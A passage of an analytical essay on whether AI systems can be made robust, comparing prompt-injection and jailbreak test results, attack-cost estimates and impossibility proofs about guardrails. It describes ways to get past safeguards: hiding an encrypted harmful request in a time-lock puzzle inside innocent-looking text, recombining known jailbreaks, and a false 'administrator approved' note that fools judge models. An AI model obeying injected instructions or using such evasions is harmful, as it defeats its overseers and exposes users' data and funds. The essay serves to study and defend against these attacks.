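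Engineers can accept that an agent will sometimes be fooled and limit what it can do when that happens. Blockchain News reports that OpenAI compares its agents to customer-support staff, who can issue refunds only up to a limit set by other software. If the limit is $50, no wording will get an attacker a $500 refund. The attacker might still obtain 1,000 refunds of $50, so the company also needs a limit on the total or a way to detect repeated refunds.

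OpenAI applies the same idea to private data. If an agent tries to send information from a conversation to a third party, its Safe Url feature is meant to detect the attempt, show the user what would be sent, and block it unless the user agrees. This works only if the feature detects the transfer and the user reads the message. People who approve hundreds of harmless requests may well approve a harmful one, much as volunteers missed rare tools in cluttered pictures.

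Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter design in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted web pages and emails but can't take actions. Conventional software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks forbidden combinations, such as sending a private file to an address found on a web page.

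In this design, no text on a web page can add a step to the program. The guarantee depends on the rules being right, and it doesn't cover false information. If a hotel's website falsely lists a pool, the agent could still believe it. The design also makes the agent somewhat less useful. The agent completed 77% of the tasks in a standard benchmark, compared with 84% for an agent without the protection.

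The same trade-off affects every attack score. An agent that refused to open any web page would have an attack success rate of zero, so buyers also need to know how much useful work an agent does with its defences on.

### Five scores for one model

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan and from Anthropic's own browser tests. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a review of a rival model by the German IT company ctsd, gives another figure for attacks hidden in documents, emails and web pages.

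| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | 0.2% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Browser agent, without added safeguards | 3.7% |
| Browser agent, with added safeguards | 0 of 129 scenarios |
| Hidden instructions, in the comparison with GPT-6 Astra | 4.8% |

A salesperson could quote the fourth row and a critic the fifth, and both results would be real. The rows differ in who attacked, how many times they tried, what protected the model, and what counted as one case.

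The two Gray Swan figures differ only in the number of attempts. If every attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, the share of cases in which at least one of 15 attempts succeeded would be:

1 − 0.998¹⁵ ≈ 3.0%

Gray Swan measured 2.0%. This happens when some cases are easier to break than others, because a second success in a case already broken adds nothing to the score. If 96.7% of the cases were impossible to break and each attempt on the other 3.3% had a 6% chance of succeeding, one attempt would succeed in about 0.2% of cases and 15 attempts in about 2.0%, as Gray Swan found.

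The difference matters if an attacker is willing to make more attempts. After 100 attempts per case, the attacker would have succeeded in 3.3% of cases if only a few cases are weak, but in 18% if each attempt has an independent chance of success. The published figures fit the first pattern better, but we can't tell from them whether the remaining cases are unbreakable or just take more than 15 attempts. An adaptive attacker may also improve with practice, so that the 100th attempt is more likely to succeed than the first.

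On the same benchmark, attackers had succeeded within 15 attempts in 5.5% of cases against Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May. In June, Anthropic described Mythos 5's result as the best yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. Opus 5 beat it the following month, with an attack success rate of 2.0% compared with 2.6% for Mythos 5. Models are clearly getting better at resisting the attacks in this benchmark. But a developer that trains against similar attacks could improve its score faster than its resistance to new ones, so testing on new attacks would provide stronger evidence.

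### What zero in 129 means

Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is impressive, but by the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. If a company's agents encountered 10,000 hostile pages similar to those in the test, up to about 230 attacks might succeed. This limit holds only if the 129 scenarios are a fair sample of what attackers will try, which nobody can guarantee.

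The zero also describes the whole product rather than the model alone, because it applies only with Auto Mode on. This feature scans incoming material for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions before the agent carries them out. Without these protections, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.93% of the time against the smaller Sonnet 5. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of scenarios out of 129 (five would be 3.9%), so both probably count attempts. If so, comparing 3.7% with zero means comparing a rate per attempt with a rate per scenario.

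VentureBeat reported that the browser agent running on Opus 4.8 had also resisted attacks in all 129 environments when its safeguards were on and its "thinking", the reasoning it writes out before acting, was off. With thinking on, attacks succeeded on 0.5% of attempts with safeguards and 31.5% without. The bigger change in Opus 5 was therefore in the model's own resistance, without safeguards. If the two tests counted attempts in the same way, attacks on Opus 5 without safeguards succeeded less than an eighth as often as those on Opus 4.8.

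### One model in two settings

A model's resistance to attacks can depend heavily on the setting. According to VentureBeat, no attack on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 and since replaced, succeeded in 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment, even without added safeguards. The results were very different when it operated a computer through a graphical interface, clicking and typing as a person would.

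| Opus 4.6 using a graphical interface | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Within 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 78.6% |
| Within 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |

The claim "Claude Opus 4.6 resists prompt injection" would have been reasonable for a programmer using the first setting but badly wrong for an office using the second. An agent that works through a screen sees material from many sources at once, and it can do far more with a mouse and keyboard than with a few coding tools. Both differences probably helped the attackers, but we can't tell from the figures how much each contributed.

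The attempts were again far from independent. If each had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one in ten attempts would succeed 86% of the time, but even with 200 actual attempts, at least one succeeded only 78.6% of the time. Every attack seems to have failed in a few scenarios.

The test may have used few scenarios, since 78.6% and 57.1% match 11 and 8 out of 14. If it did use 14, the model resisted attack in three more scenarios with the safeguards than without them, and the 95% interval around 57.1% runs from about 29% to 82%. The test would still show that persistent attackers often succeeded, but it would be too small to measure precisely how much the safeguards helped.

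### Scores for OpenAI's models

OpenAI reports "robustness", the share of attacks that fail, so a higher number is better. It separates direct attacks, where the hostile text arrives in the conversation itself, from indirect ones, where it arrives through a tool, a document or a web page. The table converts OpenAI's scores into attack success rates, using figures from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), ctsd and Cross.

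| Model | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% | 2.87% |

The difference between GPT-6 Sol's robustness scores of 99.99% and 97.13% is easier to see as failure rates, which are one in 10,000 and about one in 35. The second rate matters more to people who use the model as an agent, because agents spend much of their time reading material that strangers wrote.

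GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% on the indirect test may be a step backwards from GPT-5.6 Sol, or OpenAI may have made the test harder between the two releases. OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is compatible with a worse result on the indirect test, since a model can get better at refusing malicious users while getting worse at ignoring malicious instructions on web pages.

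None of these scores applies to Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest public models at the end of 2026, and newer versions may be less resistant than older ones. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the models' safety documentation, reports that OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the two models refuse after it saw their resistance to jailbreaks get worse. That change came within months of a release that OpenAI had described as a clear improvement. A claim about resistance to attack should therefore give the exact version of the model and a date.

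### How much effort an attack takes

A success rate depends on how many attempts the testers chose to make. Testers can also let attackers continue until they succeed and record how much time or money they spent. This suits universal jailbreaks, because an attacker needs to find only one.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts looked for a universal jailbreak that would get each system to answer requests related to biological weapons. They found one for the first system in ten minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second system took them more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and they had to develop a new attack. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

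The institute also found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. A fair summary of these systems would include both that the experts still got through and that one system withstood a team of specialists for most of a working day. "Safeguards have become 40 times better" leaves out the first fact, and "every system can be broken" leaves out the second.

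The 40-fold figure compares only two systems, so it doesn't establish a trend. It also comes from biological misuse, one of the areas that developers defend most heavily. In other areas the institute usually found jailbreaks much more easily, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Systems with openly available weights were particularly hard to protect, because anyone who downloads one can undo its refusal training and switch off the models that monitor it. Developers also can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

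For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, measured how many dollars an attacker would spend to find a universal attack. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area, such as chemical or cyber attacks. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts and built a toolkit that automatically recombined them. The cost estimate assumes that the attacker has the same toolkit. FAR.AI then sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models under identical conditions.

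| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all areas tested, $24 for cyber attacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found, probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found, probably more than $14,000 |

The most expensive of these four models to attack cost more than 200 times as much as the cheapest, so saying "AI systems cannot resist deliberate attacks" obscures a large difference between them. FAR.AI attributes this difference to engineering effort. Every weakness it found was of a known type that other developers could already defend against.

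The $14,000 is a lower limit, much like the limit from a test with no failures. It would be the same for a model that takes $15,000 to break as for one that takes $15 million, so the costs of breaking the two strongest models may differ greatly. FAR.AI says its figures assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, experts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also kept some of its attacks out of the test. The figures exclude the cost of building the toolkit, which an attacker starting from nothing would have to cover in some form.

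The results are consistent with the UK institute's finding that it could break everything it tested, because the institute's specialists invented new attacks, while FAR.AI's program recombined old ones and was run on newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, likewise reported no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, though a specialist with more time might still find one.

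FAR.AI argues that safety depends on the least protected advanced model attackers can reach, because they can choose their target. On that view, the most important number in its table is the $58 for that model. The argument is weaker if that model is much less capable in the dangerous subject than the best-protected one, because a cheap jailbreak then gets the attacker worse help.

The price of finding a jailbreak also doesn't show how long it will keep working. An attacker who spends $14,000 on one pays $14 per request if it works for 1,000 requests, but $1,400 per request if the developer blocks it after ten. Developers can therefore make attacks more expensive by reacting quickly, even if they can't prevent the first success. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that after one jailbreak technique led the US government to impose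 export controls in June 2026, Anthropic added a classifier that it said blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". If exactly 99% were blocked and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Most people would probably lose their account before making that many attempts, which a success rate doesn't take into account.

### Whether larger models favour the attacker or the defender

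More capable models make fewer ordinary mistakes, but they are not reliably better at resisting attacks. When the UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, test scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute concluded that resistance depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into defences. A more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands a language or code that the weaker model monitoring it does not.

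In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) attacked families of open models that ranged from a few million weights to more than ten billion. Without specific safety training, larger models were not consistently harder to attack. The success rate of attacks rose smoothly as attackers used more computing power.

When Howe and colleagues then gave the models adversarial training, larger models learned to resist attacks from fewer examples, although each example took more computing power to process. The attacker had the advantage for every model they studied, because when the defender doubled the computing power used for training, the attacker needed less than twice as much computing power as before to keep the same success rate.

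That advantage shrank as the models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders of sufficiently large models might eventually gain the advantage. This is an extrapolation from models much smaller than today's leading ones, and mostly from simple tasks such as recognising spam. It also covers only adversarial training, whereas the products that did best in 2026 combined trained models with separate monitors and limits on what an agent could do. The experiments give little support to the claim that attackers must always win, or that larger models will solve the problem without further work. Apostol Vassilev has instead used a mathematical proof to examine what safeguards can achieve in principle.

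## What impossibility proofs show about AI robustness

Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), which the magazine IEEE Security & Privacy published in May 2026, applies a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel to chatbots. Gödel showed in 1931 that no finite, consistent set of rules can prove every true statement of mathematics. Guardrails, the rules and filters that keep a chatbot from giving harmful help, are also finite in number. In June 2026 NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, presented the result as proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. A sound proof would justify the word "cannot" because it would also cover systems that nobody has built yet, which no test can do.

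### The argument step by step

The proof concerns a chatbot whose policy forbids some prompts. Vassilev defines Γ as the set of all prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". A checker is a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof, and returns 1 only if the statement is true and the program can verify the proof.

Γ is infinite because it has no longest prompt. An attacker can lengthen any prompt in Γ by starting it with a harmless question about the weather and an instruction to ignore that question. The new prompt still asks for the same forbidden thing, so it is also in Γ.

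The next step is a statement about a forbidden prompt x and a number n:

T = "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits"

T concerns how far the prompt x can be compressed, meaning how short a program can output it. A very short program can print "ha" a million times, but printing a million random letters takes a very long one. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of n bits or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, so only finitely many prompts can be compressed that far. Since Γ, the set of forbidden prompts, is infinite, infinitely many forbidden prompts cannot be, and T is true of those.

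A program could go through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs in order of length, give each pair to the checker, and stop when the checker accepts a proof of T for some prompt, outputting that prompt. Its instructions don't depend on n, and writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits. If the instructions take 10,000 bits and n is a million, the whole program is about 10,020 bits long. But if the checker accepted a proof, this program would output a prompt that, according to the proof, only programs of more than a million bits can output. That is a contradiction, so the checker never accepts such a proof. For large n, T is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, and the checker can't confirm it for any of them.

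This part of the argument works. It is essentially a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, restricted to forbidden prompts.

### Does a forbidden prompt get through?

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. That doesn't follow, because T is about compression, and a filter can block a prompt without determining how far the prompt can be compressed. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt containing the word "bomb" will block "bomb" followed by any amount of random text, whether or not anyone can prove that the text is incompressible. This one rule covers infinitely many prompts, so having a finite number of rules is not in itself a weakness.

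By definition, Γ contains prompts that the policy blocks, so the system already stops every prompt in the proof. If Γ instead contained the prompts that the policy ought to block, the program in the proof would need a way to tell which prompts are forbidden, because it has to go through them in order of length, and a filter could use the same method.

A filter that refuses everything shows the gap most clearly. For this filter, Γ contains every possible prompt, and each step up to the contradiction still works. But no forbidden prompt gets through, because no prompt does. The theorem is true of this filter and Vassilev's conclusion is false of it, so the theorem can't imply the conclusion. This filter is useless, but a bank's chatbot that accepts only 500 approved questions, matched word for word, is also a counterexample, and customers might find it helpful. The proof doesn't rule out such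 filters because it lacks a premise about how many harmless prompts a filter has to accept.

Vassilev also mentions a more relevant kind of statement, "x is an adversarial prompt". Suppose someone proved that no checker could confirm this for a particular x. Even then, the prompt would get through only if the filter accepted everything it couldn't prove to be forbidden. A cautious filter could refuse everything it couldn't prove to be harmless, though it would also turn away some harmless prompts. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) has a similar gap. It argues that a language model combined with a proof checker will always have blind spots, and that an attacker "could potentially" exploit them. If the system acts only on what it has proved, a blind spot makes it refuse something true, which may be a nuisance but isn't a security breach.

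Real chatbots limit prompt length, so Vassilev gives a separate proof for a finite set of prompts. This proof also needs n to be large. But a program can contain a prompt and print it, so no prompt needs a program much longer than itself. Once n is well above the maximum prompt length, T is false for every prompt. The preprint handles this case by noting that the checker then doesn't confirm T. But the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't confirm, and a correct checker shouldn't confirm a false one. The argument might still work for some intermediate n, but the preprint doesn't show that such an n exists.

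If the set of possible prompts is finite, a filter could in principle look up every forbidden prompt in a table. Nobody could build that table, since 26 letters and a space can form about 10¹⁴³ different strings of just 100 characters. Vassilev is right that no organisation can test every prompt. This limits what testing can establish, but it doesn't show that every filter lets some forbidden prompt through.

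No published rebuttal of the proof seems to have appeared by early December 2026. News coverage mostly repeated the conclusion, as in Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute's successful attacks suggest that the headline may be true of current chatbots, but they can't show that it will be true of all future systems.

Vassilev's practical advice doesn't depend on the proof. NIST lists three measures: constantly searching for new attacks, regularly releasing updates to block them, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when one succeeds. The sensible aim is to make a new attack cost more than attackers can spend, and developers can measure progress towards it with cost estimates like FAR.AI's.

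### Rewriting dangerous prompts

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on wrappers, which rewrite each prompt before the model sees it. Every prompt has a danger score, and prompts below a threshold count as safe. No wrapper can leave all safe prompts unchanged, which is the paper's premise about usefulness, while also making every other prompt safe and being continuous, meaning that similar prompts get similar rewrites. The proof assumes that some prompts are safe and some unsafe, and that the space of prompts is connected, with no gaps.

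Suppose the scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.5. The wrapper makes no change to prompts that score 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999. Because it is continuous, it must also make no change to the prompt they approach, which scores exactly 0.5. That score isn't below the threshold, so the wrapper has failed.

This argument guarantees only a borderline failure, which a safety margin can make harmless. If harm begins at a danger level of 0.6, a wrapper can leave prompts up to 0.5 unchanged and replace every more dangerous prompt with the prompt at 0.5. This wrapper is continuous and lets nothing harmful through, though it needlessly alters prompts between 0.5 and 0.6. Bhatt and colleagues also prove that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe, but only where danger rises faster than the wrapper can reduce it.

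Bhatt and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, so the conclusions follow from the premises. Lean can't check whether the premises describe a real product. For example, many guardrails either accept a prompt or refuse it, and that switch isn't continuous. They say that their theorems don't cover blocklists, classifiers that refuse prompts, filters on the model's answers, safety training or human review.

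### Images close to a border

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, studied how far an attacker has to move an image to change its label. Their simplest case treats images as points on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. When n is large, almost all of the sphere's surface lies close to its equator. Suppose a classifier gives a certain label to no more than half of the sphere. A random point that belongs to that class is then either misclassified or within a distance ε of a point with another label, with a probability of at least:

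1 − V × √(π/8) × e^(−(n−1)ε²/2)

V measures how concentrated the class is by comparing its peak density with the density of an even spread over the whole sphere. The table uses n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, on a sphere where opposite points are about 3.14 apart.

| Concentration V | Points misclassified or within 0.1 of another label |
|---|---|
| 2 | at least 99.2% |
| 100 | at least 58% |
| 1,000 | no guarantee |

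Real photographs are highly concentrated, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. According to Shafahi and colleagues, the exact properties of real images, and therefore the resulting limits on robustness, are unknowable. In their experiments, classifiers for small colour photographs were much easier to fool than classifiers for handwritten digits, even though both kinds of image had almost the same number of pixel values. This suggests that the variety of the images matters more than their size. Shafahi and colleagues call their title question, "Are adversarial examples inevitable?", "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how one measures a change.

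The theorem also applies to a perfect classifier. With V = 2, two classes can each fill half of the sphere evenly. A classifier that divides the sphere exactly between them never makes a mistake, but at least 99.2% of the points are still vulnerable under the theorem, because a short step takes them across the border. After that step, they actually belong to the other class. The vulnerability that the theorem proves therefore leads to errors only if the altered image still shows the original object, as a stop sign with stickers does.

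### Accuracy against robustness

Bhatt and colleagues also cite a proof by Dimitris Tsipras and others that robustness can conflict with accuracy. As an invented example of such a conflict, suppose an AI system that reads road signs can use a sign's outline, which gives the right answer 95% of the time and which small alterations can't change. It can also use 10,000 faint colour cues. Each cue is 0.03 for a stop sign and −0.03 for any other sign, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

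A single cue is barely better than a coin toss, but the average of all 10,000 gives the right answer 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift each cue by 0.06, which is far less than the noise, reverses the average and cuts its accuracy to 0.1%. The designer can choose 99.9% accuracy with almost no resistance to attack, or get 95% accuracy with or without an attack by relying on the outline alone. If the outline were always right, the designer wouldn't have to choose, so the trade-off depends on which cues the data contain. Madry and colleagues lost accuracy through adversarial training, which is evidence that real images can involve a similar trade-off, at least with the methods of 2017.

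Robustness may also require more training data. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) describes an artificial task that a model can learn from one example. Learning to resist small changes to the input takes more examples, and the number grows with √d, where d is the number of features. For a photograph with 150,000 colour values, √d is about 390, and many developers could collect that much extra data.

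### Filters and cryptographic puzzles

The proof in Ball, Gluch and colleagues' *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) uses a time-lock puzzle, which its maker can solve quickly but everyone else can solve only with a long calculation. The solver starts with a number r and squares it t times. After each squaring, the solver divides the result by n, the product of two secret prime numbers, and keeps the remainder.

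If n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, squaring ten times modulo 77 gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can instead multiply 7 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 60, find that 2¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and calculate 2⁴ = 16. With very large primes and billions of squarings, this shortcut saves nearly all the work.

An attacker can use such a puzzle to get a harmful request past a filter:

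1. The attacker encrypts the request, using the puzzle's solution as the key.
2. The attacker hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in an ordinary-looking prompt. Programs that generate text choose words partly at random, so the attacker lets the hidden data determine those choices.
3. The filter has too little time to solve the puzzle, and can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.
4. The chatbot recovers the hidden data from the choice of words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it.

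Ball and colleagues prove that there are chatbots that no filter can protect if the filter runs much faster than the chatbot and must accept innocent prompts with high probability. The second condition rules out a filter that refuses everything. The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist and that innocent prompts vary a great deal.

The proofs don't show that every chatbot behaves this way. The chatbot in the proof looks for hidden puzzles and obeys whatever it finds inside. Ball and colleagues admit this may be contrived, but they argue that contrived weaknesses have led to real losses, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. A weaker form of the problem already exists when a chatbot can decode messages that its filter can't. Developers can respond with a stronger filter or one that inspects the model's internal workings, which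 the main theorem doesn't cover.

Ball and colleagues prove another theorem about filters that read the chatbot's answers. It covers even filters with more computing power than the chatbot, but only where judging whether an answer is harmful is extremely hard. It may not apply to a filter that has to recognise a bomb recipe, for example.

### When an assumption turns out to be false

A theorem that depends on an assumption is only as secure as that assumption, and in October 2026 computer scientists had to give up one they had used for decades, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced it in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be true together, where each condition has a form like "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. The hypothesis was that every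 method takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some fixed c greater than zero.

OpenAI published a method for solving 3-SAT whose exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables, n, roughly as n × log log n / √(log n). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. Both companies have Lean proofs. If the hidden constants in OpenAI's formula were 1, the exponent for a million variables would be about 967,000, compared with 1,000,000 for trying every combination. Neither calculation could ever finish, so the hypothesis can be false while hard problems remain impractical to solve.

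Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding k people in a network who all know one another. If the hypothesis had been true, no method could have done much better than the obvious one. Fortnow points out that such conclusions may still be true even though the hypothesis is false, but someone would have to prove them another way. None of the robustness theorems described above assumed the hypothesis, so its refutation doesn't affect them.

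Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes an older list of reasons for believing conjectures like these. One is that many people had worked on the problems without success, which, according to the list, is worth noting but is not mathematical evidence.

Some cryptographic assumptions lost support a month later. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, explains that an AI found a quantum method for solving certain structured lattice problems, which several new encryption standards rely on. In theory, these problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers. The method is far too slow to use, and Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that it poses no immediate threat. Ball and colleagues' main construction is unaffected because it uses repeated squaring instead. But their theorem would also lose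 its support if someone found a fast way to solve time-lock puzzles.

### How common a failure is and what it costs to find

Even a correct proof that a successful attack exists does not show how hard that attack is to find. Every message encrypted with a 128-bit key has a key that unlocks it, but people still rely on encryption because an attacker might have to try up to 2¹²⁸ keys (about 3.4 × 10³⁸). Shafahi and colleagues likewise point out that adversarial examples may exist but be too hard to compute.

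People who attack chatbots rarely have to search blindly, since they can build on old jailbreaks and learn from the chatbot's replies. A proof that a successful attack exists would apply both to a model that could be broken for $58 and to one that would take longer than the age of the universe to break, so it can't help a buyer choose between them. It also can't show how often the model fails for ordinary users. If "reliably" allows one failure in a million uses, a system can have weaknesses and still be reliable in ordinary use.

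### Guarantees for narrower properties

Developers can sometimes guarantee one specific property against every possible prompt. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies gates, which check each action an AI agent proposes before it takes effect. Ray's example is an assistant that handles email and payments under three rules:

- It must never email personal information to anyone who isn't on an approved list.
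- It must never send any recipient more than a fixed total per day.
- It must send nothing after the user withdraws permission.

A gate can enforce the payment rule exactly. Suppose the limit is $100 and the assistant has already sent someone $70 today. The gate allows another $25, which brings the total to $95, and then blocks a transfer of $10. No jailbreak can change this arithmetic, as with OpenAI's example of a refund limit. The guarantee requires a trustworthy clock and a gate that the assistant can't bypass.

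Ray proves which rules a gate can enforce without ever blocking a permitted action. Every violation of such a rule must happen at a definite step, and the gate must be able to detect that step from the actions so far and any facts it can check. The payment limit and the ban on sending after permission ends both qualify. "Every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation" doesn't, because the gate has to allow or block a payment before it can check whether a confirmation follows. It can't force the assistant to confirm a payment it has allowed, and blocking the payment may stop a permitted action.

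These results contradict the broadest reading of Vassilev's conclusion. The payment gate is a finite guardrail that holds against infinitely many prompts, but only for one property. Certificates for small changes to photographs are similarly narrow.

The rule about personal information is harder to enforce, because no simple calculation can identify personal information in every email. The gate relies on a judge, usually another AI model, that makes mistakes. Ray shows how to choose the judge's threshold so that the average risk of a violation stays below a target, provided that future violations resemble the ones in the calibration data. The threshold that meets the target may block everything.

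That happened in Ray's experiments. With a target of 5%, all 23 judges had to block every request. With a target of 10%, a judge based on the small model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the violations but blocked 78% of the harmless requests. The test used just 132 short instructions, and stronger judges might do much better.

An attacker can also weaken the guarantee by changing what the judge sees. If δ is the target, H is the number of steps in a task, and η is the most that an attack can raise the judge's chance of missing a violation at any step, then:

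risk of a violation ≤ δ + H × η

For a ten-step task (H = 10) with δ = 5% and η = 2%, the limit rises from 5% to 25%. In Ray's tests, a short false note saying that an administrator had approved the request raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges. If η were 20% in the same task, the formula would guarantee nothing.

Ray also ran an agent under attack 949 times with and without a strict gate. With the gate, successful attacks fell from 45 to 4, but the gate blocked 78% of the agent's actions, and the agent's task completion rate fell from 25% to 18%. In a separate comparison of 389 matched runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it. Blocking an action changes what an agent tries next, so developers have to test the agent and the gate together.

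## Why absolute claims about AI are hard to justify

Ray's payment gate supports the absolute claim that nobody receives more than the daily limit, provided its clock is right and the assistant can't bypass it. Most absolute claims about AI have much weaker support. They usually take one of four forms, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | What would prove it | What would refute it | Evidence people usually offer |
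|---|---|---|---|
| "AI cannot do X" | Proof that no existing system does X, however people use it | One existing system that does X | A few systems that failed a test |
| "This system never fails at X" | Proof covering every input it may meet | One failure | A clean test record |
| "No AI can ever be made robust" | Proof covering every possible design | One design that meets the stated definition of "robust" | Successful attacks, or a theorem about a narrower case |
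| "AI systems fail at X" | One failure if it means "some do", a broad survey if it means "nearly all do" | Proof that none fails if it means "some do", many successful systems if it means "nearly all do" | A striking failure by one system |

The word "reliably" changes what counts as a counterexample. One correct reading refutes "AI cannot read a snow-covered sign", but refuting "AI cannot read snow-covered signs reliably" requires measuring a system's error rate. Under the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 correct readings in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below one in 1,000. Showing that a system is unreliable takes far fewer tests. If it misreads ten out of 100 snowy signs, its error rate is almost certainly above one in 1,000. That result justifies calling the system unreliable in snow, but it doesn't justify the same claim about AI in general.

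Whether the claim "No AI can ever be made robust" is true depends on what "robust" means. Nothing meets a standard of never failing. But if "robust" means withstanding an attacker with a budget of $1 million, the answer may change as defences improve, and no theorem described so far settles it.

The claim "AI systems cannot respond reliably to rare events or deliberate attacks" combines "AI cannot do X" with "AI systems fail at X", because it is general and does not specify how many systems it covers.

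### From "these systems failed" to "AI cannot"

People who write "AI cannot do X" usually reason from tests, and the reasoning has four premises:

1. Some AI systems failed a test of X.
2. The testers got the best out of those systems.
3. Other systems available at the time would also have failed.
4. Later systems will fail too.

A claim about the present needs only the first three.

A failed test is usually good evidence about the system tested, but it matters how the testers chose the questions. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, describes test sets built by searching for questions a particular model gets wrong. If that model makes any mistakes at all, it will score zero on the finished test however good it is, and similar models will also do badly. The same method could produce a test on which a careful human scores zero, because people disagree about the answers to some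 questions. Bowman found a 2020 paper that used results from such a test set to claim that language models "do not take into account the presence of negation in sentences".

The second premise fails when a test under-elicits a system's ability, meaning that the same system would have done better if used differently. A test score is therefore a lower limit on what a system can do. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, give the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This revealed abilities that researchers had thought the models lacked. Gemini 4 Carbon likewise did far better on the mathematical questions in Humanity's First Exam at a higher reasoning setting, with no change to the model. Rescorla expects existing models to manage many new tasks once they have suitable tools and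 directions.

Testers can reduce this doubt by trying different prompts, settings and tools. If none of them helps, the failure is better evidence of a real limit. For example, more reasoning barely improved the same Gemini model's score on visual questions.

Under-elicitation is a bigger problem for claims that a system "cannot" do something than for claims that it "does not". If hospital staff type short questions into a chatbot and never change its settings, a tester who does the same will measure the error rate that patients are exposed to, even if an expert could get better answers.

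The third premise requires a fair sample of systems. Bowman randomly sampled ten of the papers analysing language models at a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five looked only at BERT, a Google model from 2018. BERT did slightly worse than chance on one test of common-sense reasoning, while DeBERTa, released in 2020, got 96% right. Anyone who treated BERT as typical in 2021 would have badly underestimated the best models. Even models tested together can differ greatly, as FAR.AI found when it estimated the cost of jailbreaking them.

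No test can establish the fourth premise, because later systems don't exist yet. A theorem that covered every possible design could establish it. Without one, people have to extrapolate from earlier systems, and those extrapolations have often been wrong.

### What happened to earlier negative claims

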